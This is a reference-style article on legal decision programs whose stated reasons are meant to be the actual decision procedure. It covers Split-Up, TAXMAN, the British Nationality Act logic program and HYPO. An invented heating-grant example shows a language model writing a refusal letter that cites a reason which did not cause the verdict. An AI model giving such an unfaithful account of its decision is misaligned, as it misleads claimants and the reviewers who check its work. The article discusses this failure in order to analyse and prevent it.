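# Adjudication Systems Whose Stated Reasons Are the Decision Procedure

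## What does it mean for stated reasons to be the decision procedure?

Courts, tribunals and benefit offices usually have to explain how they apply the law to particular people. The grounds they give the parties for a verdict are their stated reasons. For example, a claim fails because the claimant's savings are over the limit, or a tenant must leave because the landlord gave proper notice. A losing party reads these reasons to see whether an appeal is worth the money, and a higher court reads them to check the decision. In most legal systems, though, writing the reasons is a separate activity from reaching the verdict, and an outsider cannot check that the stated reasons are the ones that produced it. Since the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built programs whose stated reasons are the steps by which they compute the verdict.

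### The realist charge

Long before computers, people suspected that stated reasons do not match how decisions are made. Legal realism, a movement among American lawyers in the early twentieth century, held that judges often decide first and look for reasons afterwards. In one of the best-known accounts, *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, described handling a difficult case by going through all the material, brooding over it, and waiting for a hunch. He sharply distinguished the decision from the "apologia" for it, and wrote of judges generally that "the ratiocination appears only in the opinion". In one patent case, his hunch was that the device was a real invention. He then wrote a supporting opinion so learned that even the lawyer who distrusted hunches accepted the result. Hutcheson thought that good judges work this way in close cases and that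 they ought to.

Reasons are a post-hoc rationalisation if the decision-maker composes them after reaching a verdict on other grounds. How often judges do this is partly an empirical question. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges general reasoning puzzles and legal problems designed to trigger known errors of intuition, such as hindsight bias. They concluded that judges mostly decide by intuition but sometimes override it by deliberating. This supports much of Hutcheson's picture, but allows that reasoning may sometimes determine the verdict.

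The realist charge leads easily to what might be called the parity argument. If human judges rationalise, the argument goes, then reasons that a machine writes after the fact are no worse than the ones people already live with. Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1997) come close to saying this in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*. They write that judges supply a rationalisation for decisions that rest on their values, and that the program does so "in a similar manner". Daily Journal's *AI v. Judicial transparency* (2025) offers a milder version, setting the opacity of AI tools beside evidence that some human judges fail to apply legal principles consistently.

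One reply is that the comparison is false. Paar (2026) holds that AI differs in kind from human judges and lacks, among other things, the ability to give reasoned justifications. Another reply, which needs less theory, is that AI can justify a verdict with less effort than a human judge. By Hutcheson's own account, the judge struggles to find reasons that will "pass muster" with critics, and presumably abandons some hunches because he can't find any. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects AI to make opinions much cheaper to produce. If a system can write a respectable opinion for either side in seconds, its opinions are weaker evidence that the verdict was defensible.

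The designs in this reference are a different response to the realists. They change the order of work so that there is no verdict until one is derived from the reasons, and they don't try to change the psychology of judges.

### Faithful reasons and good reasons

Stated reasons are faithful when they report what actually produced the verdict. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) point out in *SpArX* that an explanation can match all of a neural network's inputs and outputs and still misdescribe how the network gets from one to the other. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights.) This matters for legal policy because some proposed remedies for opaque AI rely on such explanations. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) classes the opacity of legal AI as an "easy" problem, one for which we can at least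 imagine a remedy, and lists among the partial remedies techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Such an estimate is itself a model of the original model, so someone has to check whether it is accurate.

A system is faithful by construction when it computes the verdict from the stated reasons, so at that step the stated reasons cannot differ from the ones that determined the verdict. The derivation is the recorded chain of rules and facts from which the system computed its verdict. Because the derivation is a record of the computation, nobody has to investigate whether the two match.

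Stated reasons can be the decision procedure without being good reasons. A verdict's justification is what makes it legally right, which may differ from what caused it. If an official refuses a claim out of dislike for the claimant's accent, and says so in the letter, the stated reason is faithful but does not justify the refusal. Hutcheson's comic model is Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who settles lawsuits by rolling dice. When the dice happen to favour the party with the law on its side, the verdict is justified, but the justification played no part in producing it. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* makes the same point against AI judges, arguing that a program might accurately predict what a good judge would decide, but that a prediction based on correlations in legal texts does not rest on the kind of rationale a valid decision needs.

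### Two tests

Two tests separate reasons that decide a case from reasons that accompany a decision.

The recomputation test is whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons and the facts alone. A stranger given both, and nothing else from the file, should reach the same verdict. Reasons that end with "in all the circumstances" fail because the verdict then depends on something unstated.

The change test checks whether altering a stated reason changes the verdict whenever it should. Some alterations should make no difference. For example, if a claim fails on two independent grounds, it should still be refused when one of them is removed.

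Neither test is enough on its own. A skilled rationaliser can pass the recomputation test by reaching a verdict first and then choosing a rule that produces it. The change test exposes this, because changing that rule would not change the verdict. For a human judge, the change test is mostly a thought experiment, since nobody can rerun the judge with one reason altered and everything else the same, but one can rerun a program this way as often as one likes.

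### One claim, two systems

Suppose a council pays a winter heating grant on three written conditions. The claimant must be at least 66, have savings under £5,000, and live in their own home, not a care home. A 70-year-old woman applies. She has £4,000 in savings and lives in her own flat. Some years ago the council refused her a different grant.

The council first tries a scoring system that has learned its points from old files. It adds half a point for every year of age over 60 and four points for living at home, and it takes off one point for every £1,000 of savings and five for any earlier refusal. It pays at five points or more. The woman's score is

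$$5 + 4 - 4 - 5 = 0,$$

so the system refuses her. A language model then receives the file and the verdict and writes a polite letter. The reason in the letter is that her savings are too high.

The letter fails the recomputation test because her savings are under the limit and she meets the other two conditions, so anyone applying the written conditions would give her the grant. It also fails the change test. With no savings at all, she would score four and the system would still refuse her. Without the earlier refusal, which the letter doesn't mention, she would score five and get the grant.

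Her neighbour is also 70 and living at home, with no earlier refusal and £9,000 in the bank. He too scores zero and gets the same letter, but in his case the stated reason is true, because £9,000 is over the limit. If the council raised the limit to £10,000 and put the new figure in its letters, he would still score zero. The calculation never used the written limit, which agreed with the original verdict only by luck.

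Now replace the scoring system with a program that applies the conditions directly:

$$\text{pay} \iff (\text{age} \ge 66) \land (\text{savings} < 5000) \land (\text{lives at home}).$$

The program checks the woman's age of 70 against the minimum of 66, her savings of £4,000 against the limit of £5,000, and her address. All three conditions are true, so it pays. These checks are the derivation, and a clerk can repeat them by hand. The program would refuse her if her savings rose to £6,000 or the limit fell to £3,000, but it would still pay, correctly, if she were 75. The neighbour's verdict would change if the limit rose to £10,000. The earlier refusal cannot affect the computation because it does not appear in any of the conditions.

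### Split-Up

Real systems are rarely as clear-cut as either of these. Split-Up, which John Zeleznikow, Andrew Stranieri and colleagues developed in Australia during the 1990s, falls between them. It is the most instructive contrast with the designs in this reference because its developers deliberately separated inference from explanation.

Split-Up advises on how a court would divide a couple's property on divorce. A judge of the Family Court in Melbourne asked for such a program in 1991. Its makers hesitated because the statute lists the factors a judge must consider but gives no guidance on how to weight them. Different judges reach different results on the same facts. Lawyers say a legal term has open texture when its application to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance, and the judge's discretion over weights makes outcomes even harder to model. Rules worked well enough for the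 preliminary question of which assets the court may divide. Zeleznikow and Stranieri had experts arrange the factors relevant to each spouse's percentage in a hierarchy, which broke the question into 35 smaller ones. Neural networks answered 21 of these, and hand-written rules answered the rest. The training data came from 103 decided cases.

The system produced its explanations separately from its conclusions, using a scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In this scheme, an argument has a claim, the data for it, a warrant that licenses the step from data to claim, and a backing that supports the warrant. In the makers' worked example, the data are that the husband contributed much more than the wife, that the two have similar future needs, and that the marriage is of average wealth. The claim is that he is likely to receive 65% of the property. The warrant is that courts reward past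 contributions and take future needs into account if they are significant, and the backing is a section of the Family Law Act and a precedent. A user who doubts the result sees the data first, and can then open the argument behind any item of data or ask for the warrant and the backing. The makers stress that such an explanation is independent of the method that produced the claim, so it would read the same whether the 65% came from a network, a set of rules or anything else.

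The two tests detect that independence. A reader can see from the data and the warrant why the husband should get more than half, but not why he gets 65% rather than 60% or 70%. The network's weights determined that number, and the explanation does not include them. If the warrant is removed or reversed, the answer is still 65%. Changing the data can change the result, because the data are the network's real inputs. Matthias Grabmair, in Governatori and colleagues' *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022), reads Split-Up more favorably, as an early example of transparent machine learning in law. He has a point, since dividing the problem into small steps lets a user see which intermediate conclusion went against them. But the user cannot see how the network weighed the data, and in a discretionary field the weighing is most of the decision.

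### Right answers without the right rules

One might hope that none of this matters if the network is accurate enough. A program that agrees with the law in 99 cases out of 100 has surely picked up the law, and then a letter reciting the law would be faithful after all. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested this hope on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Since he had written the rules himself, he could check what the networks had learned. There were six conditions:

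1. The claimant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid four of the last five contributions.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant's capital is no more than £3,000.
6. The hospital is within a set distance if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient.

He generated 2,400 training cases, half of which qualified, and added 52 irrelevant items of information to each. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output) correctly decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases.

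He then varied one condition at a time while keeping the other five satisfied. The two smaller networks awarded the benefit at almost any age, however young. In the largest, age had some effect, but the threshold was far too low and differed by fifteen years between men and women instead of the five in the rule. The combination of distance and patient status had no effect in any of the three. The networks had reached 99% accuracy while effectively treating two of the six conditions as always met.

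The arithmetic behind this is simple. Bench-Capon had built 200 of the 1,200 failing cases to fail each condition, and filled in the other details at random, so that most of them failed several conditions at once. On his simplifying assumption that a case built to fail one condition has an even chance of failing any other, a network that knows only $k$ of the six conditions will miss about

$$200\,(6-k)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

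failing cases. For $k=4$ that comes to 25 cases out of 2,400, or an accuracy of about 99%, very near what he observed. When he tested the networks on failing cases that broke exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

Retraining on those harder cases helped considerably, although the retrained networks still put pensionable age about fifteen years too low. But researchers can only build such a training set if they already know the conditions. In a real field of law, where a network is used because nobody has managed to write the rules down, they could not tell that two conditions were missing. In his commentary for Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues' *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, Bart Verheij made the general point that rules that mimic past decisions need not be the rules people used to make them.

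Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the 1993 experiment with modern tools in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* and again got about 99% accuracy overall. On test sets that isolated the age condition and the distance condition, the same networks scored between 50% and 53%, barely better than chance. Twenty times as much training data of the original kind raised those scores only to between 60% and 67%. They also tested real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must pay for damage, which they reduced to ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on about a third of the possible cases were 98% to 99% accurate on the ordinary test. But when the only unmet condition was that the act could be imputed to the defendant, they still imposed liability 87.5% of the time.

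If one of these networks decides cases and a separate program writes the decision letters by restating the statute, every letter will list conditions that had no bearing on the verdict. High accuracy makes this harder to notice, because the letters will nearly always look right.

### Five designs and three places to fail

Researchers and governments have tried five main ways of making the verdict depend on the reasons:

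- Rule-based programs, such as TAXMAN, which dealt with American corporate tax, apply hand-written legal rules to a description of the facts.
- Case-based programs, such as HYPO and its successors, compare a new case with precedents by means of factors. A factor is a stereotyped fact pattern that favours one side, such as "the plaintiff took security measures". A factor that comes in degrees, such as the number of outsiders who learned a secret, is a dimension.
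- Rules as code is the practice of publishing or running legislation in an executable version.
- Some language models reason in writing before they decide. This visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, looks like a derivation but does not always settle the answer that follows it.
- Other systems join a language model to a solver, a program that computes by fixed logical rules what follows from given statements. The model translates the law and the facts, and the solver derives the verdict.

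In all five, reasons can fail in three places. The heating grant shows each of them.

- The computation fails when the verdict does not come from the stated reasons, as with the scoring system and its letters.
- Encoding is the work of turning legal text or past cases into a form that a program can execute; when a language model does it, the name is autoformalisation. It fails when the executable version departs from the law, for instance because a programmer counted a husband's savings as his wife's.
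- The facts fail when what goes into the program is wrong. Much of this turns on fact classification, which means deciding whether the facts of a case fall under a legal term or factor. If the woman's flat is in a sheltered block with a warden, somebody has to decide whether it is her own home or a care home. An official who has taken against her can enter "care home", and the program will refuse her with a flawless derivation.

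## How does a rule-based program decide a case, and what does its record show?

The heating-grant program is a simple rule-based program with one rule and three conditions. In a real statute, a condition usually depends on a definition elsewhere, which depends on further definitions. A program has to follow these chains down to facts that somebody can supply.

### TAXMAN

One of the earliest such programs was TAXMAN, which the American law professor L. Thorne McCarty described in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977. It dealt with corporate reorganisations. Shareholders who swap their shares for shares in another company ordinarily owe tax on any gain, but the US Internal Revenue Code exempts swaps that form part of certain reorganisations. A user gave TAXMAN a description of a transaction, and the program classified it as a type B, C or D reorganisation (Kuźniacki 2019, *The Marriage of Artificial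 Intelligence and Tax Law*). In type B, one company buys control of another with its own voting shares. In type C, it buys substantially all of the other company's assets instead. In type D, a company transfers assets to a second company that it or its shareholders control.

McCarty argued in *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant* (1980) that what is hard for lawyers can be easy for programs. Most lawyers find corporate tax law baffling, but it is about things that lawyers invented, such as shares and dividends. McCarty described these abstractions as "drained of much of the content of the ordinary world", and a few statements can capture everything legally relevant about a share. Assault cases are simple for first-year law students because the students already know how and why people hurt each other. A program lacks this knowledge, and a few statements can't capture everything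 legally relevant about a punch.

McCarty and the computer scientist N. S. Sridharan gave examples of such statements in a paper for a Canadian AI conference (CSCSI, *Proceedings of the Third Biennial Conference*, 1980). The paper is about TAXMAN's successor, TAXMAN II, but it shows the method clearly. The facts of a case form a network of objects and relations. For example, a company named New Jersey has issued 294,271 common shares, and an ownership relation links a person named Phellis to 250 of them. Precise legal concepts are templates that the program tries to match against the network. In the template for a type B reorganisation, one company acquires something from a second company's owners and controls the second company immediately afterwards. The template's constraints require the first company to receive shares in the second and to pay with its own voting shares.

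The program expands control and acquisition into more detailed templates because neither is a basic fact. Control becomes ownership of a certain percentage of the second company's shares. An acquisition becomes a series of exchanges, an exchange becomes pairs of transfers, and a transfer becomes a change of owner between two times. At the lowest level, the program compares patterns with facts like Phellis's 250 shares. If the first company adds some cash to its offer, the transaction is no longer type B because the statute requires an exchange "solely" for voting shares, and that failed constraint is the reason for the verdict.

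Such a program can only consider the steps in the description it receives, but tax courts often consider more than that. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer set up a company just to pass some shares to herself and wound it up within days. The US Supreme Court agreed that the steps fitted the wording of the reorganisation statute but still made her pay the tax, because the transaction had no business purpose. A program that matched her steps against the statutory pattern would have exempted her. McCarty hoped that TAXMAN would eventually handle this distinction between form and substance, but according to Kuźniacki, it never did.

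### Prototypes and deformations

By 1980 McCarty and Sridharan considered the original TAXMAN "seriously deficient" as a model of legal reasoning because of open texture. In McCarty's view, lawyers and judges construct and modify the most important legal rules while arguing about particular cases, but a template's boundary has to be set beforehand.

TAXMAN II therefore kept templates for precise statutory rules, but vaguer concepts, such as "taxable income", were to have a prototype (a fairly concrete example) and a sequence of deformations (ways of turning one concrete example into another).

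The main illustration was *Eisner v. Macomber*, a Supreme Court case of 1920. A company had paid its shareholders a dividend in the form of extra shares in itself, and the question was whether those shares were income. A lawyer for the government can start from a cash dividend, which is clearly income, and change it one step at a time. Suppose the company pays in another company's shares, and then suppose it pays in its own. A lawyer for the taxpayer can start from shares that simply rise in value while their owner does nothing, which nobody treated as income, and change that example until it too becomes a dividend in shares. The two lawyers reach the same facts with opposite answers. (The taxpayer won.)

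This is much closer to how lawyers argue, but unlike template matching, it doesn't always settle the verdict. Two chains of deformations can both be sound, and something else then has to decide between them. The theory was also hard to implement, and nobody did so fully for more than ten years, partly because nobody had defined a prototype precisely enough.

### A statute as a set of rules

A group at Imperial College London avoided the problem by looking for a statute with as little open texture as possible. They chose the British Nationality Act 1981 and described the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). The Act consists largely of definitions, depends relatively little on other laws, and was so new in the summer of 1983 that no court decisions had complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages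 in two months without expert legal help. The full translation has about 500 rules. The group ran about 150 of them, covering how people acquire citizenship, on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

They wrote the rules in a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can execute. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions:

$$A \;\text{ if }\; B_1 \text{ and } B_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } B_n.$$

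Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement (1 January 1983 or later) is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. As a rule, slightly reworded, this becomes:

> $x$ acquires citizenship on date $y$ under section 1(1) **if**
> $x$ was born in the UK, **and**
> $x$'s date of birth is $y$, **and**
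> $y$ is not before commencement, **and**
> $x$ has a qualifying parent on $y$.

Two further rules define the last condition. A person has a qualifying parent on a date if at least one parent is a British citizen or is settled in the UK on that date.

The first version of this rule concluded only that $x$ is a British citizen. Then the group reached section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2). To apply that, the program needs a record of which subsection made someone a citizen, so the group added the section number and the date to the conclusion. Later sections required larger changes. Section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, which can give the child a legal father for the first time, so the group had to change "parent of" to "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it.

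Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that they wrote the rules by trial and error. They compared the finished rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can rigorously prove what follows from axioms, but cannot show as rigorously that the axioms are the right ones.

### Peter's case

Prolog applies rules by backward reasoning, working from the conclusion to the facts. To establish $A$, it finds a rule with $A$ as its conclusion and tries to establish the rule's conditions, $B_1$, then $B_2$, and so on. It can establish a condition by using another rule, looking up stored data, calculating, or asking the user. If one rule for $A$ fails, it tries the next.

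Sergot and colleagues print a sample consultation about a boy named Peter. The user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 under any section of the Act. The program prompts for his date of birth (3 May 1983), checks whether he has died (no) and whether he was born in the UK (yes), and then prompts for his father's name.

When the user types "why" instead of answering, the program responds with the chain of rules it is applying, starting with the one nearest the question, so the user can see why the father's name matters. If someone is Peter's father, that person is his parent. If a parent was a British citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter has a qualifying parent. The other conditions of section 1(1) are already met, so if Peter has a qualifying parent, he became a citizen at birth. If he became a citizen then and hasn't stopped being one, he is a citizen on 16 January 1984.

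The user enters "William", and the program must then establish whether William is a citizen. William was born in the UK, but in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot apply. The program checks whether he was an abandoned infant or adopted, and both answers are no. It then checks section 11(1), which made people British citizens at commencement if, immediately before it, they were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right of abode in the UK. William met both conditions. After two last questions, about whether Peter has renounced his citizenship or lost it by official order, the program confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

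The user types "how". The program prints the rule it used for its conclusion and four numbered conditions that it has established. Typing "how 2" opens the second condition, which has its own rule and its own conditions. Apart from some routine checks on William, the whole structure is this:

- Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 under section 1(1).
  - He is alive on that date (from the user).
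  - He acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983 under section 1(1).
    - He was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 (from the user).
    - That date is after commencement (calculated).
    - He had a qualifying parent on that date.
      - William is his father (from the user).
      - William had been a British citizen since commencement, under section 11(1).
        - On 31 December 1982 he was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right of abode (from the user).
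  - 16 January 1984 is after 3 May 1983 (calculated).
  - He has not ceased to be a citizen (no renunciation or removal, from the user).

This is both a proof and a record of how the program reached its answer. Nobody wrote a separate explanation. The program kept the rules and facts that succeeded and left out the attempts that failed, such as checking whether William was a foundling.

Peter's proof passes the recomputation test because anyone with the rules and the user's answers can check each line and reach the same verdict. The change test needs more care. If William were neither a citizen nor settled in the UK, this proof would fail, but the program would then check Peter's mother. If she qualified, Peter would still be a citizen, and the proof would name her instead. The record therefore gives one sufficient ground for the verdict and may omit others. Which ground it gives depends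 on the order in which the programmer wrote the rules.

### When failing to prove something counts as disproving it

The last line of Peter's proof is negative, and Prolog can't prove a negative directly. Instead it uses negation as failure, which treats "not $Q$" as true if every attempt to prove $Q$ fails. This is safe when the program has all the relevant information, so that anything it can't prove is false. Sergot and colleagues found that it worked well for most of the Act, especially for exceptions. For instance, section 11(1) has an exception in section 11(2). If nobody can show that William falls under the exception, it is natural to assume that he doesn't.

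Negation as failure also affects what a losing party can learn. One successful proof is enough to grant citizenship, but a finding that someone isn't a citizen requires every possible proof to fail. The first part of the Act contains six routes to citizenship, such as birth, adoption and descent. A full record of the finding lists the failed proofs, and its reliability depends on the assumption that no routes or facts are missing.

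That assumption fails in section 1(2), which covers abandoned infants. If someone finds a newborn abandoned in the UK after commencement, the law treats the child as born there after commencement to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The natural translation makes the child a citizen unless someone can show that the child was *not* born in the UK after commencement or *not* born to a qualifying parent. Each condition contains two negatives, one from "unless" and one from "the contrary".

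Take the condition about parents, and let $Q$ be the statement that the child has a qualifying parent. Write $\sim\! P$ for "the program fails to prove $P$" and $\neg P$ for "$P$ is false". The Act requires

$$\sim\neg Q,$$

meaning that nobody has shown that $Q$ is false. If the programmer uses negation as failure for both negatives, the program computes

$$\sim\;\sim Q.$$

Now suppose nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot prove $Q$ because no parent is identified, so $\sim\! Q$ succeeds. This makes $\sim\,\sim\! Q$ fail, and so the whole rule fails. The program therefore does not conclude that the child is a citizen.

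| What is known about the parents | Result if both negatives mean failure to prove | Result the Act intends |
|---|---|---|
| At least one qualifies | Citizen | Citizen |
| Nothing | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Neither qualifies | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |

The only row that differs covers the case this section of the Act was written for. On the faulty reading, a foundling benefits only if somebody can show that a parent qualifies, and most foundlings have no known parents. Sergot and colleagues noticed that this result was the opposite of what the Act was meant to do. The derivation would still accurately record that the program refused the child because it could not find a qualifying parent. Every step would follow from the coded rules, so a clerk who checked the logic would find no mistake. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the rules with the Act or notice that the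 outcome was absurd.

They avoided the problem by replacing the inner negatives with positive statements that the program could try to prove. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK", and "not born after commencement" became "born before commencement". For the parents, they wrote a rule that required the program to prove that the child has an identified father and an identified mother and that neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the program cannot prove this, so the child is a citizen. If both are known, it must still establish that neither was a citizen or settled in the UK at the time of the birth. Writing out every way of *not* being a citizen was impractical in such a large Act, so the program asked the user instead, which the group admitted was "not entirely satisfactory".

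The exercise also revealed a gap in the law. A foundling can become a citizen because the parents are unknown. If someone identifies the parents years later and shows that neither qualified, the child should logically lose citizenship, but the Act has no provision for this, and the drafters seem not to have foreseen it. In January 1984 the group demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had worked on the Act. The officials said that such programs could help with drafting, which is one of the aims of rules as code today.

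Robert Kowalski, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, returned to negation in the same Act in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). He wrote that the obvious problem with negation as failure is that it treats every definition as complete, whether or not the law intends this. One remedy is to use it only for concepts whose definitions a programmer has explicitly declared complete. Sometimes the Act itself makes a definition complete. Under section 37(4), for example, nobody can hold the status of Commonwealth citizen except under the Act.

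Another of Kowalski's examples shows how an encoding can make a program infer reasons without evidence for them. Under section 40(5), the Secretary of State must not deprive people of citizenship without being satisfied that it is "not conducive to the public good" for them to remain citizens. A programmer might translate this as a rule that if the Secretary of State has deprived someone of citizenship, then the Secretary of State is satisfied about the public good. Given any deprivation, the program would infer that the minister had the required reason. The rule would never stop an unlawful deprivation, and it would supply a justification for each one. Kowalski instead writes the requirement into the rules that permit deprivation, as a condition that must be met first.

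### Vague terms and ministerial discretion

Even this Act contains vague phrases that it doesn't define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program reaches them only at the lowest level, after working through all the other definitions. Sergot and colleagues took the simplest approach of assuming that a vague term applies and attaching that assumption to the answer. The program's conclusion is then that Peter is a citizen *if he is of good character*. The researchers considered adding rules of thumb based on past cases but decided against it.

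A conditional answer tells the reader which part of the decision the program has made and which part a person still has to make, whereas the learned systems described earlier blend the two into one score. But someone must decide whether the condition is met before there is a verdict, and the derivation doesn't show how to decide that. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what terms such as "good character" mean. A user who answers the question may get it wrong, and the program contains no case law to correct the answer. If most of the disputes in an area are about good character, a flawless proof of everything else doesn't help the parties much. The legal scholar Philip Leith went further and attacked the whole idea of turning statutes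 into logic programs.

Discretion leaves a similar gap in the record. Under one clause, the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years if he "thinks fit" in the special circumstances of a case. The group wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for the longer limit, with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. The proof for a late applicant therefore includes the fact that the Secretary of State agreed, but not why. Here the program reproduces the law accurately, because section 44(2), which Kowalski quotes, excused the Secretary of State from giving any reason for discretionary decisions under the Act.

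### Why are the rules right?

Researchers who built expert systems, programs meant to give the advice of a human specialist, had meanwhile found another limitation of such records, which is that they can show which rules a program applied without showing why anyone should accept those rules. The best-known expert system, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections and could also respond to "why" and "how" with its rules. William Clancey tried to use those rules to teach medical students. One rule was that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth, so it could report that it had applied the rule but could not give the reason for it.

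The programmers also did not record why they put MYCIN's rules and conditions in a particular order. MYCIN checked that a patient was over 17 before considering whether the patient was an alcoholic, because the programmers assumed that children aren't alcoholics. It established that an infection was meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made the same criticism of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. The program could explain that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm. Swartout compared such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. When medical students and junior doctors tried out the program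 in 1979, they asked, among other things, why it recommended reducing a dose. Swartout did recognise that explanations taken straight from the code have the advantage of always agreeing with what the program does. If programmers write the explanations separately, they can change the code and forget to change the text.

The same criticism applies to the nationality program. Its proof shows that Peter is a citizen because his father was one, but it doesn't explain why a father's citizenship should matter, or why a parent who is merely settled in the UK is enough.

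The best reply is that law differs from medicine. A medical rule is right only if it reflects how bodies work, so a doctor who can't find out why a rule holds has cause to worry. Section 1(1) is binding because Parliament enacted it, and an official who cites it has given the legal reason, even if the policy behind it is foolish. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore regard legislation as the obvious objective foundation for a legal program. They note that even officials who rarely open the statute, such as those who decide British social security claims, work from materials ultimately based on it.

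This reply works for the statute but not for everything in the program. The program's rule for foundlings, for instance, makes them citizens from the date they are found, while the Act implies that they are citizens from birth. Sergot and colleagues chose the later date because nobody is likely to know the exact birthday, and they acknowledged that this was an approximation. A proof that relies on this rule will cite section 1(2), although Parliament never enacted that date. The reply is also weaker for vague terms, because judges often interpret a doubtful word by considering the provision's purpose, which the program does not record.

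Swartout's remedy was to have the computer write the program. His system, XPLAIN, started from medical facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something makes it more dangerous. It combined these into detailed instructions and recorded how it had done so. When a user asked why it needed a patient's calcium level, the resulting program could cite the danger to the heart. These justifications are faithful in the sense that the principles produced the rules, but XPLAIN gives no justification for the principles themselves. The method also seems hard to copy for statutes, because legislators may have supported the same statute for conflicting reasons.

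Clancey later had doubts about his own demand. In 1983 he had found that physicians often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. Some of the justifications taught to students were false. For example, students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, although researchers had discredited the explanation. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that people can come up with any number of rationalisations for or against a rule. He now wanted programmers to record a design rationale, meaning what went wrong with the previous version and how the new one deals with it. For the nationality program, this might be a note that parenthood has a date attached because section 47 allows parents to make a child legitimate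 by marrying after the birth.

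## How do HYPO and its successors argue from precedent?

The nationality program had to leave terms like "good character" to a person. A lawyer faced with such a term looks for past cases, and so does HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. Bench-Capon considers it the most influential project in the history of AI and law in *HYPO'S Legacy*.

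*Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) introduces the method with a family quarrel in which nobody has a rule that settles the matter. A twelve-year-old boy whose parents won't let him see a film cites as precedent that they let his fifteen-year-old sister go. They reply that she is three years older. This distinguishes the precedent, meaning that it points to a difference that justifies a different outcome. The boy then cites another precedent, that Noah's parents let Noah see the film.

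HYPO deals with American trade secret law. A company that sues over a stolen secret has to show that the information was valuable, that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant obtained it by dubious means or used it knowing it was confidential. Defendants usually reply that the information was available elsewhere or that they developed it themselves.

### Dimensions and the claim lattice

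HYPO compares cases by dimensions, which pick out the legally important aspects of the facts, because cases can be alike in law even when their bare facts have little in common. Bench-Capon mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous but didn't look dangerous.

Each of HYPO's 13 dimensions has prerequisites that determine whether it applies to a case. Each also specifies a fact that makes a case stronger or weaker, and the direction in which that fact counts. For the disclosure dimension, the more outsiders the plaintiff told the secret to, the weaker the plaintiff's position. Some dimensions have only a few settings, such as the eight grades of security measures, and some have one. For example, a bribe paid by the defendant to the plaintiff's employee helps the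 plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant.

Bench-Capon gives two reasons why it would not have suited HYPO to plot past cases with the dimensions as axes and use statistics to draw a boundary between wins and losses. Lawyers don't reason that way, and such methods need hundreds or thousands of cases, while HYPO had only 33.

Instead, HYPO lists the dimensions that apply to the new case and retrieves every past case that shares at least one of them. It arranges these in a claim lattice, a diagram with the new case at the top and the closest precedents just below it. Let $D(x)$ be the set of dimensions that apply to case $x$. For a new case $c$, precedent $p$ is more "on point" than precedent $q$ if

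$$D(q)\cap D(c)\;\subsetneq\;D(p)\cap D(c),$$

that is, if $p$ shares everything with the new case that $q$ shares, and something else as well.

One precedent outranks another only if it shares with the new case every dimension the other shares, and at least one more. In *USM v. Marson*, a dispute about rivets, one precedent shares three dimensions with the new case and another shares two. Neither outranks the other, because the two are not both among the three. This ordering avoids having to judge whether, say, a bribe matters more than a lax security policy, but it means several precedents can tie for first place, even if different sides won them.

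### Arguing *Crown* in three steps

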